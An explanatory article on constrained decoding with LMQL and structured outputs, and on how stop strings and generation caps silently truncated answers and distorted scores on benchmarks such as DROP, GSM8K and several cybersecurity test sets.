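# Constraining language-model outputs with programmatic prompts: stopping rules, permitted answer sets and their effect on reliability

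## Prompts written as programs

Constraining a language model's output means specifying in code, before the model runs, where an answer must stop and which answers are allowed. Programmers do this when another program will process the answer, such as one that sorts hotel reviews into "positive" and "negative", or an evaluation harness, which runs a model on benchmark questions and computes its score. They use constraint languages, which are programming languages or libraries that let them write the fixed text of a prompt, leave gaps for the model to fill and attach rules to those gaps. *Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, ETH Zurich, 2022) introduced a full early example, LMQL (Language Model Query Language). LMQL programs are short enough to read line by line, and they already include the main controls found in later products.

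### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, units that are often smaller than a word. A common word is usually a single token that includes the space before it, while rarer words are split into several tokens. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, "She sells seashells by the seashore." is eleven tokens long. "Seashells" is three tokens (" seas", "hell" and "s"), as is "seashore".

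Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After the model produces these probabilities, a separate procedure called decoding picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until decoding picks a special end-of-text token or another stopping condition is met.

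Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 raises the top token in the example from 0.67 to 0.87. Greedy decoding avoids randomness, but it can miss the most probable text as a whole. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B, greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search is a compromise that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.

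None of these procedures ensures that the text suits its intended use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this problem by applying a technique from the researchers Reynolds and McDonell to the question "What is the circumference of the earth?" The programmer first gets the model to name an expert on the question, then pastes the name into a second prompt, which asks how that expert would answer. The name has to fit into the middle of a sentence. Some completions from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fit, such as "a physicist" and "an astronomer". Others are "a man named David" and "actually Mother Earth herself?", and another starts with a William O'Malley and goes on to list a doctorate in geodesy and a professorship at Colorado State University.

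A person can ignore such things, but they can cause errors in a program that pastes the completion into its next prompt or compares it with an answer key. Newer models follow a request for "just the name" far better than GPT-2 did, but a program that calls a model a million times will still encounter failures. The software developer Simon Willison described the same problem with JSON, a standard text format made of named fields, in *OpenAI*, a short post on that company's formatting features. He found that OpenAI's older settings usually returned valid JSON, but "there was always a chance that something could go wrong".

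### The parts of an LMQL program

In the form that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, an LMQL program has five parts:

- The decoder names the decoding procedure: `argmax` (greedy decoding), `sample` or `beam`.
- The query is the prompt, written as ordinary Python code. Every free-standing string in it goes to the model as text. A name in square brackets inside such a string marks a hole, a gap for the model to fill, and a name in braces pastes in a value that the program already holds.
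- The `from` clause names the model.
- The `where` clause states rules for the holes, for instance that an answer must stop at a certain phrase, have fewer than twenty words, be an integer or come from a fixed list.
- The distribution clause, which is optional, applies to the last hole. It replaces the generated answer with a probability for each string on a list.

The programmer writes the rules in terms of words and phrases, and LMQL's runtime translates them into tokens. At each step of decoding it computes a mask, the list of tokens that may come next, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. This is constrained decoding. For the expert's name, the programmer allows at most three words and ends the answer at a full stop, which disposes of Professor O'Malley's career. ("Actually Mother Earth" would still satisfy both rules.)

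The syntax has since become simpler. LMQL's *Language Reference* calls the layout with separate clauses legacy and recommends one that reads like plain Python, with each rule directly after the string it applies to. In the recommended layout, the decoder line is optional and defaults to `argmax`.

A review classifier from LMQL's *Overview* is an example of the newer form. The program contains a hotel review, has the model comment on it freely, and then has the model choose a label. The table shows one run of the program, with long strings shortened.

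| Line of the program | Text added to the prompt | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `review = "We had a great stay. …"` | none | `review` holds the hotel review |
| `"Review: {review}"` | "Review: We had a great stay. …" | no change |
| `"Q: What is the underlying sentiment of this review and why?"` | the question, as written | no change |
| `"A:[ANALYSIS]" where not "\n" in ANALYSIS` | "A:", then generated text: "The underlying sentiment of this review is positive because …" | `ANALYSIS` holds the generated text |
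| `"Based on this, the overall sentiment … considered to be[CLS]" where CLS in [" positive", " neutral", " negative"]` | the sentence, as written, then " positive" | `CLS` holds " positive" |

The prompt at any point is all the text so far, with each hole filled by the model's output. When the model decodes `CLS`, it is therefore working from the review, the question and its own analysis, so a different analysis could change the label. The rule on `ANALYSIS` forbids only line breaks (`\n`), which keeps the comment on one line and preserves the layout of the rest. The rule on `CLS` allows only three strings, each beginning with a space because the space is part of the token.

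The LMQL developers point out that without that second rule, the model could just as well write "good". This matters in their longer version of the program, where the follow-up question depends on the label. After " positive" the program asks what the guests liked, after " neutral" what the hotel could have improved, and after " negative" what the guests disliked. Since "good" matches none of these conditions, the program would skip all the follow-up questions and finish without an error message.

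The variants of this small program use constraints in three ways, and each raises different questions about reliability. The first is to end an answer. The reply to the follow-up question stops at its first full stop, which serves as a stop string, a preset piece of text that ends generation when it first appears. The second is to limit an answer to a permitted answer set, as the rule on `CLS` does. The third is option scoring, in which software computes the probability of each permitted answer and selects the most probable one, without generating text. In LMQL, the programmer gets these probabilities by replacing the rule on `CLS` with a distribution clause. For the hotel review, the probability of " positive" is more than 99.9%.

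Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also designed LMQL to lower users' bills. They measured savings of 26–85% compared with a baseline program that generated text in chunks, searched each chunk for the place to cut, and then called the model again, paying for the whole prompt each time. The 85% figure comes from a single arithmetic problem.

### From a research language to a standard feature

Development of LMQL has almost stopped. In December 2026, PyPI, the Python package index, still offered version 0.7.3, which was already in use by April 2024, according to a bug report in LMQL's *Issues* list. The newest post on the LMQL blog, from February 2024, invites users to complete a survey about "the next major version", which has not appeared. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, dated the last code change to 3 June 2024 and listed 120 open issues. LMQL is still a useful example of how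 constraints work, and its documentation remains online, but a programmer starting in 2026 would have little reason to build on it.

One cause is probably that applying a constraint requires access to the decoding loop, because the mask must act after the model scores the possible tokens and before one is chosen. Anyone can get this access by downloading and running an open-weight model, but only the company has full access to a model behind its interface. For this reason, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could test OpenAI's GPT-3 only in a limited way. When the LMQL developers added support for a new OpenAI model in October 2023, they noted that it worked with LMQL's constraints because, unlike other models in the 3.5 series, it still had the older text-completion interface.

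Several libraries still apply the idea to open-weight models. Guidance, which began at Microsoft, is the most similar, since its users also write prompts with gaps, in Python. Users of Outlines start from a pattern or a data format that the output has to match. XGrammar and llguidance are engines that other software for running models uses to compute the mask from a grammar, a formal description of the strings that count as well-formed. They don't provide a language for writing prompts. Two earlier tools that Willison mentions, jsonformer and the grammars of the program llama.cpp, could guarantee the format of an open-weight model's answer before OpenAI offered a comparable guarantee.

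Providers of hosted models now constrain outputs themselves. OpenAI launched its version as Structured Outputs in 2024. Anthropic released a beta of its own in November 2025 and has since made it generally available, and Google has a similar setting for its Gemini models. The programmer sends the prompt with a JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company compiles the schema into a grammar and enforces it through constrained decoding, the same principle LMQL uses.

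The review classifier translates easily into a schema, which would have a free-text field `analysis` followed by a field `sentiment` with an `enum`, JSON Schema's term for a list of permitted values. As before, the analysis should come first so that the label can draw on it. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the model outputs fields in the order of the schema. Anthropic also keeps this order, except that it puts required fields before optional ones.

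OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 listed values in one schema. It also accepts upper and lower bounds on numbers, which Anthropic rejects. JSON Schema has no counterpart to LMQL's distribution clause, so a programmer who wants a probability for every label has to get it some other way.

### What the providers leave open

OpenAI writes that the model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema", and Anthropic says that its feature makes retries for schema violations unnecessary. Both companies list exceptions further down the same pages.

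When a model declines a request on safety grounds, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the calling software has to handle it separately. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's launch announcement, presented a special field that lets a program detect a refusal. Answers can also be incomplete, because every request limits the number of tokens the model may generate, and an answer that reaches the limit is cut off at that point. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which resells access to models from several companies, warns customers that the result is incomplete JSON even with structured outputs switched on.

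Anthropic adds the exception that the capitalization of listed values may change. If a list contains "Conversation topic 3" next to two entries with a capital T, the output may be "Conversation Topic 3", which is not on the list, and no error is raised. This is easier to miss than a refusal or a cut-off answer, which shows up in the response's `stop_reason` field, the record of why generation ended. A scoring script that compares strings exactly would count the answer as wrong. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing strings.

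Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. Constraints in a 2026 product therefore often apply to a much smaller share of the text than they did in 2022, when LMQL's users set word limits and banned phrases for the reasoning itself.

These exceptions all concern form. The providers promise very little about content. OpenAI states that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes" and suggests clearer instructions, examples or smaller subtasks as remedies. It also warns that the constraint itself can cause errors, because the model still fills in the fields when the input is unrelated to the schema, and may make up their contents. For example, given a cake recipe and a schema for names and dates, the model may invent names and dates. OpenAI advises specifying in the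 prompt what the model should return in such cases, such as empty fields.

### Valid answers and correct answers

An answer is valid if it satisfies the stated constraint, whether or not it is true, and correct if it matches the truth or, on a benchmark, the answer key. Constrained decoding is meant to make answers valid. Whether it also raises or lowers the share of correct answers is an empirical question.

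An answer can satisfy a format rule and still be wrong, as an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues shows. They gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, a word problem about a painter who charges $60 for a large painting and $30 for a small one. The painter sold eight large and four small paintings last month, and twice as much this month. LMQL sent the individual multiplications to a calculator, and a rule required the final answer to be an integer. The model set up both products correctly, 480 and 120, but then gave 480 as the answer. The correct answer is 1,200, which is twice the sum of the two products. Because 480 is an integer, it satisfied the rule, and no rule about the form of the answer could have caught the mistake.

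An output can also be correct but unusable. If the hotel-review model had written "The guests were clearly delighted", a human reader would have accepted the verdict, but the program could not have used it because the string is not one of the three labels. Benchmark scores depend on both correctness and format, because a harness can credit a correct answer only if its code recognizes the answer in the output. Adding a constraint can therefore raise a model's score even if the model solves no more problems.

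## Stopping rules and the answers they cut off

A harness can credit an answer only if the model got as far as writing it. Four events can end generation:

- The model produces the end-of-text token.
- The text reaches a stop string.
- The text reaches the generation cap, the largest number of tokens that the model may produce for one answer.
- The mask excludes every token, including the end-of-text token, so the decoder has nothing left to pick.

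Only the end-of-text token comes from the model. The programmer sets the other conditions in advance, often before seeing any answers.

An empty mask means no continuation can satisfy the constraints. If a programmer mistakenly asks for both fewer than five tokens and more than ten, the mask will be empty after the fourth token, because a fifth would break the first rule and stopping would break the second. The decoding procedure that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe treats this as a failure to find an answer. Greedy decoding and sampling end there, while beam search drops the partial text and continues with the other candidates.

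An upper limit on length doesn't empty the mask on its own, because the end-of-text token is still available when the text reaches the limit. The answer ends normally and is valid, but it may be useless. LMQL's documentation page *Constraints* includes a prompt that asks for four different greetings in fewer than ten tokens, and the result is "1. Hello there It's nice".

### How a stop string works

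LMQL has two constraints for stop strings. `STOPS_AT(THING, "\n")` ends the hole `THING` at the first line break and keeps the line break as part of the value. `STOPS_BEFORE` leaves the stop string out. The documentation uses `STOPS_AT` in a loop that writes a packing list for the seaside. On each of five passes, the program supplies a dash and the model writes one item, such as "Sunscreen" or "Beach towels". The program resumes when the model produces a line break. Without the rule, the model could write the whole list into the first hole.

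Keeping the stop string can be a nuisance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues wrote a program that looks up terms on Wikipedia. Each search term ends at a closing quotation mark, which the program has to remove before searching.

LMQL's runtime checks the stopping rule after every token. It joins the tokens produced so far into text and tests whether the text ends with the stop string. If it does, the hole is complete and the program moves on. Because the test works on text, a stop string can span several tokens. Another of the team's programs stops at "So the odd one". The model keeps generating after "So the odd", and the hole ends once " one" follows.

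A single token can also contain more than the stop string. Many vocabularies have one token for a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. If the stop string is a full stop and the decoder picks that token, the text ends with a quotation mark, so the rule as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues formally state it doesn't apply. Software that searches the whole text will find the full stop but must then cut the text in the middle of a token.

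Comparing tokens instead of text can miss a stop string, because most vocabularies can encode the same string as more than one sequence of tokens. Software from Modular, a company that makes tools for running models, checks for single end tokens, sequences of tokens and stop strings in the decoded text. When it checks new tokens for a sequence, it also reads the last few tokens before them, in case the sequence began there.

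A programmer can combine a stop string with other rules, as in the LMQL documentation's example of a short story about life, which uses the constraint `STOPS_AT(STORY, ".") and len(TOKENS(STORY)) > 40`. In LMQL, `and` requires both conditions, as in ordinary logic, but also delays the stop until the other condition holds. The documentation's story has three sentences and stops only after the third, because the first two together contain 33 words and five punctuation marks, or roughly 38 tokens.

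A stopping rule guarantees only that the text ends at the first occurrence of the stop string or, if the programmer has set a minimum length, at the first occurrence after that minimum. The answer may still be incomplete at that point.

### Stopping the model or cutting the text afterwards

A programmer can also let the model finish and cut the text later. In the widely used LangChain library, the function *enforce_stop_tokens* cuts a finished text at the first place where any word from a list of stop words occurs. With greedy decoding, the result is normally the same as stopping the model at that point, since each token depends only on the text before it.

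The chunk-by-chunk baseline that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compared with LMQL lies between these methods. Smaller chunks require more calls, but larger ones produce more text that has to be discarded. They chose chunks of 30 tokens. In the Wikipedia program, the baseline needed five calls, so it ran the model 150 times, once per token. LMQL needed one call and ran the model 95 times. The difference in billable tokens was larger, 3,404 for the baseline against 807 for LMQL, because every new call sends the prompt again.

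Stopping the model therefore saves computation, but the rest of the answer is never generated. If the stop string turns out to be a bad choice, a programmer who kept the full texts can cut them somewhere else, while one who stopped the model has to run it again, which can require too much computation for a large benchmark.

### Decimal numbers in DROP

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran a public ranking of such models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. In autumn 2023 it added three benchmarks and reran more than 2,000 models, according to a staff member's forum post, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023). One was DROP, whose questions require a model to find facts in a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. Models had to write their own answers for DROP, whereas the leaderboard's original benchmarks had offered answers to choose from.

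The DROP scores looked wrong because most models got less than 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. DROP uses an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the answer key. A few weeks later, Hugging Face published its investigation as a blog post, *Open LLM Leaderboard*. With the help of the evaluation company Zeno, it examined the outputs of five models and found that none had given a correct answer where the key was a decimal number.

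Because the stop string was a full stop, a model that began to write 12.25 was cut off at the decimal point, leaving 12. A check that runs after each token can't avoid this, because the text so far is "12." whether the sentence is ending or the model is partway through 12.25.

The same stop string let other answers run too long. The prompt contained solved examples, and a model that imitated their layout would write its answer, leave a blank line and start another passage. A user in the forum thread gave an example in which Mistral 7B wrote "10", which was correct, and then "Passage: The 2006-07 season was the 10th season for the New Orleans Hornets", continuing until the next full stop. The extra words counted as part of the answer and lowered its F1 score. Hugging Face noted that this affected better models more, since they were better at imitating the layout.

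The scoring code also had a fault. Before comparing an answer with the key, it converts numbers to a standard form, so that 10 becomes 10.0. It finds the numbers by splitting the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, but not at line breaks. The code therefore treated "10", the blank line and "Passage" as one word, which isn't a number, and left it unconverted. It did convert the key to 10.0, so the two had no word in common and a correct answer scored zero. Stopping at a line break would have hidden this fault, but the fault is in the scorer and could affect any number followed by a line break.

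Hugging Face tried to repair the stored outputs by cutting them at the first line break and scoring them again. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, but decimal answers were still incomplete because the models had never written the remaining digits. In about 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal number and the model's answer began correctly. Counting these, other answers that might have ended too early, and those that the number conversion had spoiled, the company estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. It said that the full update had already taken eight years of GPU time (the announcement had said one), much of it for DROP. It removed DROP from the leaderboard.

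Hugging Face never did the rerun, so nobody knows how many points the stop string alone took off the scores. The rule came from EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and its harness closely followed the official DROP code. A full stop is also an easy choice. One of LMQL's own examples ends with "Therefore the answer is" and a hole that stops at the first full stop. This works in the example, where the question is about a date, but it would cut 12.25 off at the decimal point.

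### A colon in GSM8K

The same update added GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, whose stop strings also caused trouble. In *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user compared two versions of a solution to a problem that asked for the average of three typing speeds. In the user's own run, the model worked out the third speed, wrote that it would add the three speeds and divide by 3, put a colon, and then calculated the correct answer, 52. The leaderboard's version ended at the colon and was marked wrong.

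The stop strings were ":", "Question:" and "Question". They were probably meant to end the text once a model had answered and started to generate a new question, as models trained only to continue text often do. "Question" alone would have been enough for that.

A maintainer replied that the colon came from the original version in EleutherAI's harness. The leaderboard had adopted that version "with the good and less good" so that anyone could reproduce its results. EleutherAI had since changed the rule, but Hugging Face lacked the resources to rerun more than 6,000 models and postponed the correction to the leaderboard's next version.

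The thread documents a single answer, so the total loss is unknown. The loss would have varied between models because the rule, though the same for all of them, penalized those that put a colon before a calculation but not those that wrote "which gives" instead. The scores were therefore reproducible but depended partly on punctuation.

### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

The faults in DROP and GSM8K came to light because someone looked at individual outputs. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, searched for such faults systematically in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They ran ten models on them: two proprietary models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general open-weight models and four models specialized in cybersecurity.

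For each benchmark, the team compared the documentation with the released code on nine settings, including the prompt, the generation cap, the stop strings and the scoring rule. Where possible, they changed one setting at a time and measured the effect on the score. They could rescore stored outputs to test settings that act only after generation, such as the choice of extractor, the code that finds the final answer in the text. Testing caps and stop strings required running the models again.

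They identified 15 kinds of fault and checked each of the eight benchmarks for all of them. Of the 120 combinations, 34 showed a fault. For 44 of the 72 settings they looked up across the benchmarks, the documentation either gave no value or contradicted the code. None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop strings, and only one documented a generation cap that matched its code. They also ran all the benchmarks through their own harness, which used uniform settings and had GPT-5.4 extract and grade the answers. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

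The largest effect of a stop string appeared in RedSage-Bench, a benchmark of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its code ends generation at the first line break, which suits a model that replies with one letter. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, writes reasoning text first. The line break came early in that text, before any part of the answer, so the harness received an empty string. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks with the stop string and between 81.4% and 90.1% without it, averaging 85.9%.

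These runs differed in their token cap as well as their stop string. The released code caps answers at 100 tokens, and Berriche and colleagues raised this to 2,048 so that the model could finish its reasoning. They didn't measure the two changes separately. Stopping at the line break fully explains the score of zero, since it left nothing to grade, but removing that stop string and keeping the cap of 100 might have recovered much less than 85.9 points. The measured effect is confined to one of the ten models, so someone who tested the harness only on the others could have missed it.

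Another benchmark, SecEval, asks for letters only and caps output at five tokens, which is enough for that. The team ran GPT-5.4 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rejects any cap below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned an error message instead of an answer. The evaluation code treated these messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. Some contained a matching letter by chance, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a cap of 16, it scored 81.4%.

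### How much a generation cap can change a score

Some cap on output length is necessary because a model may never produce its end-of-text token. Another audited benchmark prompted models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X". In one output that Berriche and colleagues reproduce, Gemma-4 copied "ANSWER: X" literally and repeated it until it reached the cap.

An output cap that suits one task can be too short for another. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) notes that caps date from a time when typical outputs were short labels, and measures how such limits affect answers to math problems. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with reasoning mode off and greedy decoding, changing only the cap and keeping the prompts and scoring rule fixed. The truncation rate is the share of outputs that ended because they reached the cap.

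| Cap (tokens) | Correct answers | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a cap of eight tokens, accuracy was 0.08%, or one question out of 1,319. Nearly all of the improvement came as the cap rose from 128 to 512 tokens, the range in which most solutions ended. Doubling the cap to 1,024 tokens added only 1.14 percentage points.

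In the row for 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the outputs ended before the cap, yet 51.55% were correct, so the scorer must have found the right number in some truncated outputs. A model may give its answer and then continue writing until it reaches the cap. The truncation rate is therefore a sign that the cap is affecting the results, but it doesn't measure how many answers were lost.

Verma also ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens. The reasoning used all 256 tokens in every case, leaving no room for an answer. The score was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% under the same cap without reasoning. Verma warns against reading this as a comparison of the two modes, because only the run without reasoning could use the 256 tokens for its solution.

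Even very high caps can affect results. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 25 models a limit of 32,768 tokens, prompt included, on a set of logic puzzles called CogniLoad. They split each model's score into two factors:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{complete}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complete})$$

The first factor is the share of outputs that ended before the limit, and the second is the share of those that were correct. Most of the weaker models finished their answers but got them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often ran out of tokens. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two problems, although a higher limit could help only with the second. The formula assumes that every truncated output counts as wrong. It would fail for Verma's run at 256 tokens, where it would imply that 126% of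 complete outputs were correct.

### Stop strings and reasoning models

Evaluation code often stays in use longer than the models it was written for. Stop strings such as a line break or a colon were meant for models that give a short answer and then start on something else, so the first occurrence of the string was likely to come after the answer. Reasoning models write the answer last. In tests by Kaiser and colleagues, the average output was 5,869 tokens for OpenAI's o3 and 14,416 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of it presumably reasoning. Text that long almost certainly contains line breaks, colons and full stops, and it may well repeat the word "Question". If the software applies the stop string to the reasoning as well, it will very likely cut off the output before the answer.

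Programmers who run open-weight models themselves have to prevent this on their own. Berriche and colleagues did so by letting Qwen3.6 finish and removing the reasoning text before looking for the answer.

Providers of hosted models decide whether to accept stop strings, and OpenAI has dropped them for many of its reasoning models. According to the documentation of its Java library, *Class CompletionCreateParams.Stop*, a request can include up to four stop strings, but o3 and o4-mini don't support them. In *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that this model rejects stop strings although its predecessor accepted them. *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* reports the same error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's newer interface, Responses, doesn't recognize the `stop` parameter for any model, according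 to *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for the company's older interface, covers models up to the GPT-6 series and warns that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Anyone who relies on a stop string therefore has to test it with the exact model and interface they use.

An older forum thread, *Does o1-mini officially support the "stop" parameter?*, offers a likely reason for the restriction. A user tested stop strings on OpenAI's first reasoning models, which keep their reasoning hidden. One request to o1-mini ended in a server error. Another worked with the stop string "@@@", which the user had chosen because the model was unlikely to write it while reasoning. Only one person ran this test, on a very short prompt, but the results fit the idea that stop strings also acted on the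 hidden reasoning.

Anthropic still accepts stop strings, and the sample code in its *handling stop reasons* sends "END" and "STOP" to Claude Opus 4.8. These words are much less likely to appear in capitals by accident than a colon or a line break.

A rejection is safer than a stop string that silently empties the answer, but only if somebody notices the error. SecEval's code would have stored the rejection as an answer and graded it.

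### Finding the fault

The easiest check is to record why each answer ended. Anthropic returns this in the `stop_reason` field. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the value is `end_turn` if the model finished by itself, `max_tokens` if it reached the cap, and `stop_sequence` if it produced a stop string, which another field identifies. A separate value marks answers that filled the model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle, and Anthropic advises treating these as truncated too. OpenAI's older interface is less informative because its `finish_reason` is "stop" both when the model finishes by itself and when a stop string ends the answer.

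This record is enough to diagnose a case like Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench, because only a fault in the setup could produce thousands of empty answers that all ended at a stop string. The fault in DROP would have been harder to diagnose this way, because a complete "10." and an incomplete "12." both end at the same stop string. The investigators found it when they sorted the results by type of answer and saw no correct decimals.

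Every score should be accompanied by its truncation rate, which Verma recommends reporting with the cap, the typical and longest output lengths, and the stopping conditions. Verma suggests choosing the cap by raising it on a separate set of questions until almost no output reaches it and the score stops improving, and repeating this for every combination of model, task and prompt format. However, the truncation rate counts only outputs that reach the cap. An answer that ended at a stop string counts as complete, so a harness could report a truncation rate of zero even if stop strings left every answer empty.

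Rerunning the model without the stop string tests directly for the fault. The output cap must be high enough for the model to finish, and the programmer should keep the full texts to try other stop strings on them later without another run. A small sample is often enough. With Qwen3.6, ten questions would have shown the difference between no correct answers and eight or nine. In DROP, roughly a tenth of the answers were decimals, so a hundred questions would have included about ten of them, all wrong. This test should come before the full evaluation. By the time Hugging Face understood both of its faults well enough to correct them, it had run thousands of models and couldn't afford to run them again.

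## Restricting an answer to a fixed list

To restrict an answer to a fixed list, the runtime has to determine before each token which tokens could still lead to an answer on the list. A stopping rule isn't enough because it acts on text the model has already produced, and cutting that text won't help if the model writes "good" where the program allows only " positive", " neutral" or " negative".

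### The decoding loop

For the hotel-review classifier, the programmer writes `CLS in [" positive", " neutral", " negative"]`. LMQL's runtime starts with an empty answer and repeats these steps, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give as an algorithm:

1. Compute the mask from the prompt, the program's variables and the answer so far.
2. If the mask is empty, stop without a valid answer.
3. Run the model to get a probability for every token, and set the probability of all tokens outside the mask to zero.
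4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Pick a token with the chosen decoding procedure.
6. If it is the end-of-text token, stop with a valid answer.
7. Otherwise, append the token to the answer and return to step 1.

If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in the mask and 0 for all others, steps 3 and 4 produce the new probabilities

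$$q_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

Suppose the model gives " good" a probability of 0.40, " positive" 0.30, " negative" 0.05 and " neutral" 0.01, and spreads the remaining 0.24 over other tokens that don't begin any label. Without a mask, greedy decoding picks " good". The mask leaves only the three labels, whose probabilities total 0.36. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03, so greedy decoding picks " positive". On the next pass, the mask allows only the end-of-text token, because any further text would produce an answer that isn't on the list.

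Some software instead sets the log-probabilities of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which has the same result because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes this method for a retrieval system that may return only the identifiers of suitable items.

In a cruder method that needs no mask, the software lets the model finish, checks the answer and, if it fails, goes back and tries other tokens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reject this method because every discarded token wastes a run of the model. LMQL's runtime can compute the mask while the model computes its scores, so the mask need not cause any delay.

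### Can the condition still change?

Step 1 is the difficult part because most rules are neither satisfied nor permanently broken partway through an answer. "Steph" is not on a list whose only entry is "Stephen Hawking", but rejecting it would prevent the model from writing the full name. The runtime has to distinguish a condition that is false now from one that will stay false whatever the model writes next.

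LMQL does this with what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call final semantics. The runtime gives every value in a rule one of four labels:

- `fin`: the value can no longer change.
- `var`: the value may still change.
- `inc`: the value can only grow, like the text of an unfinished answer.
- `dec`: the value can only shrink.

It then works upward from the parts of a rule to the whole. A word count can only grow, so an answer that has reached twenty words can never satisfy "fewer than twenty words". A five-word answer satisfies the rule for now but could still break it. If `and` joins two conditions and one is permanently false, the whole rule is permanently false, even if the other condition depends on a hole that the model hasn't reached. A rule that the answer must be on a list becomes permanently false as soon as no entry begins with the text so far. For example, "Stephan" can't be extended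 to "Stephen Hawking".

These labels let the runtime abandon an answer at the first wrong token. By then, however, the model has already produced that token.

### Testing each possible next token

LMQL uses follow maps to rule out tokens in advance. A follow map takes the text so far and a possible next token, and returns the value and label the condition would have if decoding picked that token. The mask allows every token except those that would make the condition permanently false.

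Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with the rule `TEXT in ["Stephen Hawking"]` and a hole that already contains "Steph", which leaves "en Hawking" to be generated. The table applies their rule for lists to five possible next tokens.

| Next token | Resulting text | Condition | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "en" | "Stephen" | false, may change | yes |
| "e" | "Stephe" | false, may change | yes |
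| "en Hawking" (if the vocabulary has it) | "Stephen Hawking" | true | yes |
| "an" | "Stephan" | false for good | no |
| end-of-text | "Steph" | false for good | no |

Both "en" and "e" are in the mask because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. The model might continue with "en" and " Hawking", or with "e", "n", " Haw" and "king". The rule restricts only the text, so it allows all these splits. To include them all, LMQL's runtime scans the whole vocabulary for tokens that match the beginning of the remaining text.

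Allowing only one way to split each answer into tokens is simpler. The software runs each permitted answer through the tokenizer once and accepts only the resulting sequence. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a system that treats the fixed strings of a grammar this way. Its example is a string of three opening square brackets, which can be one, two or three tokens. The paper suggests putting spaces between the brackets as a workaround, but acknowledges that this isn't a principled solution.

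Allowing every way of splitting an answer into tokens, instead of only one, may rarely change the answer in practice. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) compared the two methods in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* and report identical outputs. Models train almost entirely on text in the tokenizer's standard split, so they give other splits little probability.

### What the mask guarantees

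Let $L_Q$ be the set of complete texts that satisfy all the rules of a program $Q$, let $u$ be the text so far, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. The tokens that can still lead to a legal text are

$$T_Q = \{\,t \in V : utp \in L_Q \text{ for some continuation } p\,\}$$

The mask $M$ contains every token that the follow map doesn't declare false for good. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prove that

$$T_Q \subseteq M$$

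The mask includes every token that can still lead to a legal answer (the set $T_Q$), because the runtime removes a token only if picking it would make the condition permanently false. No continuation could then satisfy the rules, so the removed token isn't in $T_Q$.

The converse, $M \subseteq T_Q$, can fail, so the mask may also contain tokens that lead to a dead end. This can happen when a rule refers to a hole that comes later in the program. It can also happen when a programmer writes a rule as an ordinary Python function, because the runtime can't determine what the function will return until its inputs are final. Until then, the runtime labels the result `var` and doesn't use the rule to remove tokens.

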